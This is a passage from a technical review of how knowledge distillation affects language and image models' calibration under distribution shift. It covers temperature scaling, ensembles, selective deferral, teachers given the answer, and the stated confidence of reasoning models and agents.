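
### When the teacher has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher is another version of the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* tested the simplest form, in which the teacher has the same design and amount of training as the student but a different random start. This teacher improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on familiar pages and 3.5% on unfamiliar collections.

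Some newer methods use the same model as both teacher and student but show the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without that information. This removes the need for a larger model but creates a risk on unfamiliar problems. A teacher that knows the answer can go straight to it without considering alternatives or checking its work. A student that imitates this may also stop checking, even though it doesn't know the answer.

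An invented example shows why ordinary tests could miss the damage. Suppose a student's first attempt is right on 95% of familiar problems and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Checking corrects half of its mistakes, which raises its scores to 97.5% and 75%. If the student learns to skip the checks, it loses 2.5 points on familiar problems and 25 on unfamiliar ones. On a test of familiar problems, a modest improvement in first attempts could hide the loss, and the shorter solutions would look like a gain in efficiency.

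Giving a teacher the correct answer can also make it worse at continuing a student's work. When Yang and colleagues gave their geometry teacher the answer and had it continue 91 solutions that the untrained student had left unfinished, it finished only 7% of them, compared with 18% without the answer. On solutions that the student had finished itself, the teacher's completion rate fell from 78% to 54%. The teacher went back over an earlier step in 37 of the 91 continuations, compared with 22 without the answer, perhaps because the student's reasoning didn't lead to the answer it had been given. The researchers did not train a student with this teacher, so the experiment shows a possible source of bad feedback but not how much harm it would do.

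## Calibration of small and large models when the data shift

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs does less harm if the model's confidence also drops, because the operator can then defer the low-confidence cases. A student's confidence might be less reliable than its teacher's simply because the student is smaller or had less pretraining. Models trained on correct labels, without a teacher, show how much size and pretraining matter.

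Early results suggested that small models were better calibrated than large ones. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, and that greater depth and width were among the causes. But they tested the networks on data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Temperature scaling

The same paper recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling. As in distillation, all the model's logits are divided by a single number T, the temperature, but this is done after training has finished. The developer chooses the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct answer) on held-out examples with known answers. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence but leaves its answers, and so its accuracy, unchanged.

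Suppose an e-mail sorter has two labels, complaint and praise, and always gives its preferred label a logit 3 higher than the other. Its confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−3/T))

which is 95% at T = 1. If the sorter is right on 88% of the held-out e-mails, the best T is 1.5, which lowers its confidence to 88%. Now a new kind of e-mail arrives. The logits still differ by 3, but the sorter is right only 73% of the time. These e-mails need a T of 3. With the fitted value of 1.5, the sorter is still 88% confident, so it is overconfident by 15 points. That is better than the 22 points it would have had without any correction, but the developer can't find the right value without labelled examples of the new e-mails.

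Using more held-out data from the training distribution won't improve calibration when the data shift, and may worsen it. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) reports that larger calibration sets improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones, because the correction overfitted to the clean images.

### Corrupted images and ensembles

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images altered with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. Both got worse as the corruption got stronger.

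The table summarises the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 versions. All ECE figures from here on are in percentage points, so 12.7 means 0.127.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

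Temperature scaling helped on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the median error by about three fifths and the upper quartile by less than two fifths. It made calibration worse on ad-click data, raising the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3, when the researchers simulated a shift by replacing some categories with random ones.

The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random weights. This probably works because the networks' predictions differ more on unusual inputs. If five networks classify an image as "cat" or "dog", each with 90% probability, and three predict "cat" while two predict "dog", the average probability of "cat" is only 58%. The ensemble's greater total size does not explain its advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit. If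 a student needs a tenth of its teacher's compute to run, an ensemble of five students would need half. But ensembles did not lower the median ECE on the advertising data.

### Pretrained language classifiers

The image networks in that study learned from scratch. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether pretraining makes a difference. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, each with about 110 million weights, with two older designs that have 4 million weights or fewer and no such pretraining. Each model learned a task from one dataset and then faced a related one:

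- natural language inference, from image captions (SNLI) to MNLI's wider range of text;
- recognising paraphrases, from questions on Quora to tweets;
- choosing the likeliest continuation of a sentence, from SWAG to HellaSWAG, whose examples are deliberately hard for pretrained models.

On MNLI, the older models had ECEs of 8.8 and 12.8, compared with 7.0 for the pretrained BERT and 3.6 for the pretrained RoBERTa. The difference was larger on HellaSWAG, where the older models had ECEs of 40.4 and 19.6 and the pretrained models had ECEs of about 12. On tweets, all four models had ECEs between 8.4 and 9.8, so pretraining brought no clear benefit.

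BERT and RoBERTa are also far larger than the older models, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa separates them better, because the two are about the same size and RoBERTa had more pretraining. RoBERTa was better calibrated on all three familiar datasets and on two of the three shifted ones.

Desai and Durrett also report the best temperature for each dataset separately, which shows when a temperature fitted on one dataset also suits another. The table gives the results for BERT, and its last column uses the temperature fitted on the familiar data.

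| Shift | Best T, familiar | Best T, shifted | Shifted ECE, uncorrected | Shifted ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Quora to Twitter | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

Temperature scaling halved the error on MNLI, where the two best temperatures were close, but did not help on HellaSWAG. BERT was already well calibrated on SWAG, so a developer with only SWAG data would have concluded that it needed no correction.

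### Dan and Roth's comparison of sizes

Dan and Roth (2021) ran the most direct test of size in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They used four small relatives of BERT, the smallest with 4 million weights, along with BERT-base and ALBERT. ALBERT has as many layers as BERT-base but only 12 million weights, because its layers share them. They fine-tuned every model on the correct labels, so none learned the task from a teacher.

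The researchers first tested the models on familiar data for six tasks. They then tested models trained on SNLI with MNLI data, and models trained on Quora questions with tweets. They tried temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on familiar data, and label smoothing, which in training gives the correct answer a target probability of 0.9 rather than 1 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other answers.

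In the table, the second column is the average of the six uncorrected ECEs on familiar data. The other columns are for models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI.

| Layers and width | Familiar ECE | Accuracy on MNLI | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 128 | 3.7 | 47.7 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| 4, 256 | 4.6 | 56.6 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| 4, 512 | 5.4 | 57.6 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
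| 8, 512 | 5.3 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 12, 768 (ALBERT) | 3.0 | 67.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| 12, 768 (BERT-base) | 4.5 | 69.9 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

On data like their training data, small models match large ones in calibration. The smallest model was better calibrated than BERT-base on four of the six tasks, although the middle sizes were slightly worse than either. However, the smallest model was also much less accurate. When trained and tested on MNLI, it scored 69.7%, compared with 84.0% for BERT-base. A weak model can still have a low ECE if its confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

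The smallest model was better calibrated than BERT-base when both were trained and tested on MNLI (ECE of 3.6 versus 4.7), but worse when both were trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI (19.6 versus 7.3). Its poor calibration after SNLI training therefore came from having to transfer what it had learned from image captions, rather than from MNLI itself.

The figures also suggest that the smallest model's calibration worsened more because its accuracy fell much further than BERT-base's, while its confidence fell by a similar amount. ECE is never smaller than the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, so mean confidence on MNLI was at most 67% for the smallest model and 77% for BERT-base. If both models were overconfident throughout, their confidence fell between SNLI and MNLI by roughly 17 points for the smallest model and 15 for BERT-base, while their accuracy fell by 34 and 19 points.

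On tweets, the smallest model was only 1.4 points less accurate than BERT-base, and its ECE was only slightly higher (8.9 compared with 7.6). The calibration gap may therefore result mostly from the accuracy gap, and a small model that kept its accuracy under shift might keep its calibration too.

Temperature scaling removed 44% of BERT-base's calibration error on MNLI but only 7% of the smallest model's, so it did not close the gap. Label smoothing worked much better and made the smallest model the best calibrated. It also raised that model's accuracy on MNLI from 47.7% to 56.6%, which was still 15 points below BERT-base's. Small models are therefore not necessarily overconfident, and the training target can matter more than size.

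However, label smoothing also lowers confidence on familiar data. When Desai and Durrett applied it to RoBERTa, ECE fell from 11.9 to 2.1 on the shifted data (HellaSWAG) but rose from 1.8 to 8.8 on the familiar data (SWAG). If most inputs were familiar, label smoothing would therefore have worsened the model's calibration overall.

### When size helps

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, repeated the comparison with base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and three other designs. The base versions had 109 to 140 million weights and the large versions had about 340 million. The large versions were usually slightly worse calibrated on familiar data and better calibrated on shifted data, as Dan and Roth had found. The exception was SWAG, where the large versions were clearly better calibrated on familiar data too.

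Ensembles helped these models less than they had helped image networks. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because all the members started from the same pretrained weights and so made similar predictions. The same could happen with an ensemble of students fine-tuned from one small pretrained model.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ImageNet but better calibrated under shift. Model family also mattered. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutions of older image networks, lost calibration more slowly as corruption increased.

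The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration on familiar images. One network had ECEs of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. But *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) concludes that larger models and more pretraining data both reduce overconfidence under shift.

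In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a newer study with more realistic shifts, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a different relationship between size and calibration. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from a new scanner and tissue images with a new stain. Among models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. Models fine-tuned from broadly pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift, and a comparison of two networks of the same size, one pretrained and one not, showed that pretraining was responsible.

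Size may help mainly after broad pretraining, which would help reconcile these results. Extra size did not help the networks that Ovadia's and Roschewitz's groups trained from scratch, while the language models studied by Dan and Roth and by Xiao's group were all pretrained, as were most of Minderer's image models. No study varies both size and pretraining across enough shifts to prove this explanation. If it is right, a student with a good pretrained starting point should be better calibrated under shift than one without, but still worse calibrated than a larger model with the same pretraining.

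Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve temperature scaling. The developer adds some unrelated images to the calibration set, about 10% of its size, and labels each with equal probabilities for every class. Photos of textures worked even for medical models. In the two-label example, suppose the developer adds 100 irrelevant messages to the 1,000 held-out e-mails, and the sorter is as confident about them as about the e-mails. The best T rises from 1.5 to about 1.77, and confidence falls from 88% to 85%. The sorter is then less overconfident on the new e-mails but about 3 points underconfident on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues often saw this trade-off in their experiments. For ensembles, the unrelated images often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

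All these studies measure confidence from the probabilities a classifier computes, so they provide no evidence about confidence figures written in a model's answer. The largest language model they test has 350 million weights, far fewer than the generative students of the last section. Their results are a reasonable guide to small classifiers such as the e-mail sorter, but weak evidence about generative models with billions of weights.

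### Answering only above a threshold

Deferral by confidence is a form of selective prediction. The operator sets a threshold, accepts answers whose confidence reaches it, and defers the others. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a BERT-base model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the questions in each test came from the collection the model was trained on, and half came from one of five other collections. The model correctly answered 81% of new questions from the familiar collection, but only 18% to 48% of questions from each of the others.

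At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. Using 0.6 as the threshold for both therefore accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers right, the model could answer only 48% of the questions, compared with 75% if its answers had been ranked perfectly from most to least reliable.

Temperature scaling can't fix this. With two possible answers, it never changes how the model's predictions rank by confidence, so an operator who accepts a given share of inputs, starting with the most confident predictions, will accept the same ones as before. The operator needs a way to lower confidence more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

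Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second, simple model, called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. It used the first model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training questions were familiar, and half came from an unfamiliar collection that was not the one used in the test. At 80% accuracy, the share of questions answered rose from 48% to 56%. Training the calibrator on familiar questions alone gave 54%, so most of the improvement did not require unfamiliar examples.

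The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. If every question is unfamiliar, overconfidence matters less, because the model can still rank its better answers above its worse ones. Most services, though, receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and apply the same threshold to both.

### Why a confident student does not defer

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect an operator who replaces a teacher with a student. On 1,000 familiar e-mails, each model gives 800 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.6. Of the 800, 95% are right. The operator sets the confidence threshold at 0.8, so each model defers 20% of the e-mails and lets 40 errors through.

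Then 1,000 e-mails arrive about a new product. The teacher's confidence drops to 0.6 on 500 of them, which it defers. It classifies 94% of the rest correctly, so it lets 30 errors through. The student relies on a shortcut that still appears in the new e-mails but no longer predicts the right label. Its confidence stays at 0.95 on 780 e-mails, and it defers the other 220. It classifies only 70% of the 780 correctly, so it lets 234 errors through.

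The teacher's deferral rate jumps from 20% to 50%, which would alert the operator before anyone checked an answer, while the student's rises only to 22%. Raising the student's threshold doesn't help, because its wrong answers about the new product have the same confidence as its right answers about the old ones, so any threshold high enough to defer the wrong answers would also defer the right ones.

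The operator could find the problem by checking a sample of accepted answers, but only if the sample includes enough e-mails about the new product. If these e-mails make up 5% of all accepted e-mails, the student's overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 6%.

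## What distillation does to a model's confidence

Most of the models in the last section learned from correct labels alone. A distilled student also learns from its teacher's confidence, which could make it better or worse calibrated. Most of the evidence comes from data much like the training data. Of the studies below, only *The Illusion of Certainty* measures a student's calibration on a task the student did not train on.

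### When copied confidence is justified

A student can match its teacher's average confidence and still be overconfident, because calibration also depends on the student's own accuracy. Suppose both models sort e-mails with an average confidence of 90%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time and the student 80%, the student is overconfident by ten percentage points.

In principle, training on the teacher's full probabilities should prevent this. Suppose a small student can't distinguish e-mails about late deliveries from e-mails asking about delivery times, and the two kinds are equally common. The teacher gives "complaint" a probability of 0.95 for the first kind and 0.25 for the second, and both figures are correct. The student minimises KL(t ‖ s) by giving all these e-mails the average, 0.6. Since 60% of them are complaints, the student is less accurate than the teacher but just as well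 calibrated.

The student's calibration depends on the mixture of e-mails staying the same. If customers start sending only questions about delivery times, the student will still label them complaints with 60% confidence, but it will be right only 25% of the time. The teacher's estimate of 25% will still be correct. A student that can't make a distinction its teacher makes can therefore be well calibrated on familiar data and badly calibrated after the data shifts, even if distillation worked perfectly.

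On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, KL(s ‖ t). With two possible answers, this averages the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities, which gives more weight to the cases where the teacher is most confident. In the original mixture of e-mails, the student's confidence rises from 60% to about 72%, although only 60% of the e-mails are complaints.

### Full probabilities and top choices

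A student trained only on the teacher's top choice gets no information about how confident the teacher was. It learns to predict the teacher's answer, so its confidence tends towards its chance of agreeing with the teacher. Suppose its average confidence is 95% and it agrees with the teacher on 95% of inputs, but the teacher is right on only 80%. Even if the student is right every time they disagree, its accuracy can't exceed 85%, so it is overconfident by at least ten percentage points. This overconfidence is small when the teacher is nearly always right, and grows on inputs where the teacher makes more mistakes.

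Full probabilities avoid this problem, but they become harder to copy as the teacher improves. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language-model students on their teachers' full next-token probabilities, without mixing in the correct tokens. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Students always diverged more from better teachers, and beyond a certain point a better teacher made the student worse at predicting text. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what the teacher and the student can learn, and they say a difference in size is only one cause of that gap.

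All their models learned from the same collection of English web text, so these results don't involve distribution shift. A student with a larger divergence could also be either too confident or too cautious.

### Students that exaggerate their teachers' confidence

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the student's confidence with the teacher's on each input to see which was higher. They took the probability each model gave the teacher's preferred answer, converted it to a logit, and plotted the student's logit against the teacher's.

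If the student copied the teacher perfectly, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1. A steeper line means that the student exaggerates the differences in the teacher's confidence. For example, on a log-odds scale, a line through the origin with a slope of 1.5 turns a teacher probability of 90% into 96% in the student, and one of 40% into 35%. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this by fitting lines to the low-confidence and high-confidence points.

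In most of the more than 20 combinations of models and data tested, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence or uncertainty. On images, when the teacher was unsure, the student tended to give the teacher's answer even less probability than the teacher did. On text, the student tended to be even more confident than the teacher when the teacher was confident. This text pattern was less consistent when the student and teacher had different designs.

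Neither pattern measures calibration, because the comparison doesn't account for whether the answers are right. The text pattern looks more dangerous for an operator who defers low-confidence inputs, since it puts more answers above the threshold, but a student that is more confident than an overly cautious teacher may be better calibrated. In the image pattern, a lower probability from the student doesn't always mean that the student is unsure. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 40% and the student gives it 20%, the student might be unsure, or it might be 70% confident that the picture shows a dog.

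The exaggeration also appeared when student and teacher had the same design, so a lack of capacity can't fully explain it. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, the share of a pattern that a model has learned after training for a time t is

1 − exp(−λt)

where λ here measures the strength of the pattern. A student learns from a teacher that has itself learned only part of each pattern, so its share is the product of two such terms:

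(1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT))

where T is how long the teacher trained. Take a strong pattern with λ = 2, a weak one with λ = 0.5, and a teacher that trained for T = 2. By the time the teacher had learned 90% of the strong pattern, it had learned 44% of the weak one. When the student has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 29% of the weak one.

Relying less on weak patterns can reduce overfitting, which may explain why Stanton and colleagues found that a student that disagrees with its teacher is sometimes more accurate. The proof applies to linear regression, but experiments with small neural networks showed the same tendency. The comparisons of confidence used ordinary training and test data. If the strong pattern is a shortcut, the same tendency might make a student rely on it more and be more confident in it, but these experiments don't test that.

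### Overconfident teachers

A student may also be overconfident because its teacher was. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, distilled a language model with 7 billion parameters into a classifier with 86 million. The task was to answer five-option algebra problems, so guessing would score about 20%.

They labelled the transfer set in two ways. One used the teacher's probabilities for the five options. The other used probabilities from a probe, a small network that takes the teacher's internal activity as input and is trained on the correct answers to predict which option is right. In both cases, the correct label also contributed to the student's loss.

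| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's outputs | 48 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5 | 29.4 | 6.1 |

Brown and Russell conclude that ordinary distillation passes the teacher's miscalibration to the student. The figures support this, though the student was less overconfident than its teacher. An operator who compared only those two models could think that distillation had improved calibration, even though the student was right only slightly more often than chance.

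The probe's student was much better calibrated, but part of the improvement may be because the probe had learned from correct answers for this task. A control trained only on the correct labels scored 29.3%, almost the same as the probe's student, but the calibration analysis does not include it. All the calibration results come from one dataset, with no distribution shift.

A calibrated teacher may also make the student more accurate. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled each of 17 teachers into the same two small image networks on CIFAR-100 photos. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teachers' accuracy.

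They explain this by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the correct label. If λ is the weight on imitation in the distillation loss and k is the share of the teacher's output that repeats the label, the calibrated part has a weight of only λ(1 − k). With λ = 0.8 and k = 0.5, this weight is 0.4 and the label's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the teacher adds little that the label doesn't already supply. This approximation works only where the teacher is right, because its excess confidence otherwise adds weight to the wrong answer.

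The 17 teachers differed in more than their calibration, so the correlation doesn't prove that calibration was responsible. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the teachers before distillation, which changed the teachers' confidence but not their answers. In six pairs of related networks, this consistently raised the students' accuracy, but only by 0.13 to 0.99 points. The gain was in accuracy on familiar photos, so it doesn't show that the students' confidence became more reliable.

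### A teacher that can see the solution

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues argue that on-policy self-distillation must make the student overconfident when the teacher is given extra information, such as a correct solution. They asked the model to end each response with a confidence score between 0 and 1, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's stated confidence along with its reasoning.

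Suppose the student solves a certain problem 40% of the time. A teacher that is given the solution will nearly always answer correctly, and can reasonably state a confidence of 1.0. A student that learns to state the same confidence will be overconfident by 60 percentage points, because it won't have the solution when a user asks.

In their notation, μ(x) is the student's chance of solving problem x, and μ_T(x, z) is the teacher's chance when it also sees information z. If the extra information helps on average, then

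average of [μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

and the teacher's confidence is too high a target for the student. The selection of helpful information is essential to the argument. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best estimate of the teacher's chance from the problem alone is exactly μ(x). That result requires that nobody has selected z for its helpfulness, but developers deliberately choose correct solutions. The authors add that the reverse divergence pushes the student towards the teacher's most certain outputs, as in the example of the delivery e-mails.

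They tested this on chemistry questions and on requests that require a model to call the right software tool. The table gives results for a method that shows the teacher a correct example response. Figures are in percent, except for the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy, before → after | Mean confidence, before → after | Overconfidence gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
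| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' figures, contradicting their statement that it worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more. The same happened in all four cases with a second method, which shows the teacher one of the student's own successful attempts. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, that method reduced the gap to 12.9 points.

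The models were already very overconfident before distillation, and training without a teacher left them similarly overconfident. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 16.9 on chemistry and 30.4 on tool use, compared with 15.7 and 29.8 for the second distillation method. Distillation didn't fix the overconfidence, but these results don't show that distillation caused it.

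Distillation can make confidence less useful for deferral. Zhang's group measured how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, this fell from 40% to 9% on tool use after distillation with example responses, but rose from 31% to 39% on chemistry. Ties count as failures, so the 9% mostly means the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence. No threshold can separate answers that all have a confidence of 1.0.

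The paper also describes overconfidence as pervasive among commercial models and suggests that distillation contributes to it. On the chemistry questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 99.7%, but its accuracy was 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6's average stated confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%. The companies disclose too little about their training for this comparison to be strong evidence about the effect of distillation.

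The teacher and the student are the same model, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a small student imitates a large teacher. It isolates the effect of the teacher's extra information, which an ordinary teacher of a small e-mail sorter wouldn't have.

### Replacing the confidence figure

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix called calibration-aware on-policy distillation. For each training problem, the student makes eight attempts without seeing the solution, and a program checks how many are right. The fraction that are right becomes the new confidence target, so three right answers give a target of 0.375. The developer replaces the stated confidence with this target in both the student's response and the example shown to the teacher, then continues distillation as usual. The confidence comes at the end of the response, so changing it has little effect on what the student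 learns about the reasoning before it.

Eight attempts worked much better than one, two or four. With a single attempt, every target is either 0 or 1, so the student has no intermediate values to learn from. Generating eight attempts adds computation to the method that uses example responses, but the method that uses the student's successful attempts already generates them. For tasks without an automatic check, the developer can instead count how many attempts match the answer from the teacher that is given the solution. This worked almost as well, with an ECE on chemistry of 27.1, compared with 26.6 using the automatic check.

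The repair kept the accuracy gained from distillation. On Qwen3-8B's chemistry questions, it reduced the ECE from 48.6 to 26.6 with the example-response method, but only from 15.7 to 14.1 with the more accurate second method. Another approach, which penalises poor calibration during reinforcement learning, reached a similar ECE of 14.3, but its accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for the repaired student.

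The repaired students were sometimes underconfident. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on chemistry averaged 38.2%, but its accuracy was 50.0%. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, stated confidence was about 30% and accuracy about 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to answer easy requests and defer the rest to a larger model. Low confidence is safer for this purpose than a constant 1.0, but an operator who took the small model's figures literally would defer many requests that it could have handled.

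### The repair on an unfamiliar task

The researchers then tested models on the task left out of their training. This is the only evidence here on how a student's calibration changes under distribution shift. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results with the example-response method.

| Tested on | Trained on | ECE, ordinary distillation | ECE, repaired | Accuracy, repaired | Mean confidence, repaired |
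|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 48.6 | 26.6 | 50.0 | 38.2 |
| Chemistry | Tool use | 59.9 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 33.4 |
| Tool use | Tool use | 32.1 | 22.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Tool use | Chemistry | 32.9 | 30.7 | 64.7 | 95.4 |

Ordinary distillation on tool use left the model's calibration on chemistry about as bad as before, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in calibration. The ECE on chemistry was 58.7 for the untrained model and 59.9 after distillation on tool use. Training on chemistry itself improved the model's calibration on chemistry.

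When carried over from tool use to chemistry, the repair made the model less confident but no better at recognising its mistakes. It reduced the ECE from 59.9 to 35.8, but right answers received strictly higher confidence than wrong ones 35% of the time, the same as without the repair. The model's average confidence was only 11 points away from its accuracy, so an ECE of 35.8 means that it was far too confident in some answers and far too cautious about others.

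In the other direction, the repair made almost no difference. After training on chemistry, the model was right on 64.7% of tool-use requests but stated an average confidence of 95.4%. The repair worked somewhat better for Olmo-3-7B, reducing its ECE from 57.4 to 37.1 on unfamiliar chemistry questions and from 38.1 to 32.0 on unfamiliar tool-use requests. In both cases, it also improved how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The tool-use accuracies in these comparisons are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests the test had only 68 requests, so differences of a few points there are weak evidence.

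These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the model learns a general skill of judging its own uncertainty. Training on both tasks in turn worked better, as expected under the coverage view. When Qwen3-8B learned tool use first and chemistry second, the repair gave it an ECE of 12.6 on chemistry, less than half the figure after training on chemistry alone, but chemistry was no longer unfamiliar by then.

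### Confidence in a reasoning model's wording

Users also judge a model's confidence from its wording. This matters for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and may include phrases such as "wait, let me check". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether such language matches a model's internal confidence. Another language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. For internal confidence, the comparison of teacher and student used a measure based on token probabilities, which is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. The researchers then calculated

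faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

This measures how closely the confidence expressed in a model's wording matches its internal confidence. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a model can score perfectly on a wrong answer if both are high.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on written reasoning from the teacher's model family. On two sets of expert-level questions, the student sounded more decisive and had higher internal confidence than the teacher, although the teacher was more accurate. Their overall faithfulness scores were close, at 0.785 for the student and 0.736 for the teacher on one set, and 0.766 and 0.769 on the other. The scores can be similar because the student's decisiveness and internal confidence are both higher, so they can match each other about as closely as the teacher's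 do. Gani and colleagues therefore warn against using a distilled model as a proxy for how its teacher expresses confidence.

The student's wording also became only a little less decisive when its accuracy dropped sharply. It answered 62.8% of competition maths problems correctly but only 6.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, while its decisiveness fell from 0.83 to 0.68. The second test is much harder, but the study doesn't establish how far either test differs from the training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift.

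Distillation can also make a student sound more hesitant. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to maths and science problems, its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. It had apparently learned the phrases R1 uses when checking its work without becoming less certain. Gani and colleagues attribute the change to training in reasoning, but because R1 wrote the solutions, the change is also an effect of distillation.

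Operators should therefore be careful about deferring when an answer sounds hesitant, or accepting it when it sounds decisive. When a student replaces a teacher, operators need to retest any rule that depends on such wording against correct answers.

### Confidence over many steps

Calibration is harder for agents because an early mistake can make every later step wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 papers on the subject and showed that a model can be calibrated at every step but not over the whole task.

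Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a justified confidence of 90%. If the errors are independent, the agent completes all ten steps correctly about 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, it succeeds 90% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it never succeeds. The confidence at each step is the same in all three cases, so an operator also needs to know how the errors are related to calculate the agent's reliability.

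Lin and colleagues also measured the confidence of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. If an agent can send a payment or delete a file, a warning at the end of the task would come too late to prevent a mistake.

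A distilled agent's early mistakes could also lead it into situations that the teacher's examples never covered. If it has learned the teacher's confident manner, it may continue when it should ask for help. This is only a prediction. Zhang and colleagues collect just one confidence figure per response in their tool-use experiments, and the other distillation studies here don't involve agents. None of them compares the calibration of a large teacher and its small student as they work through the same multi-step tasks. An operator who wants to replace the teacher with the student would have to make that comparison, looking at early and late steps separately.

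## Detecting inputs outside a narrow model's task

An e-mail sorter with twelve categories assigns one of them to every message, even a recipe that fits none. Its twelve softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 1/12. These probabilities compare the categories with one another and don't measure whether any of them fits.

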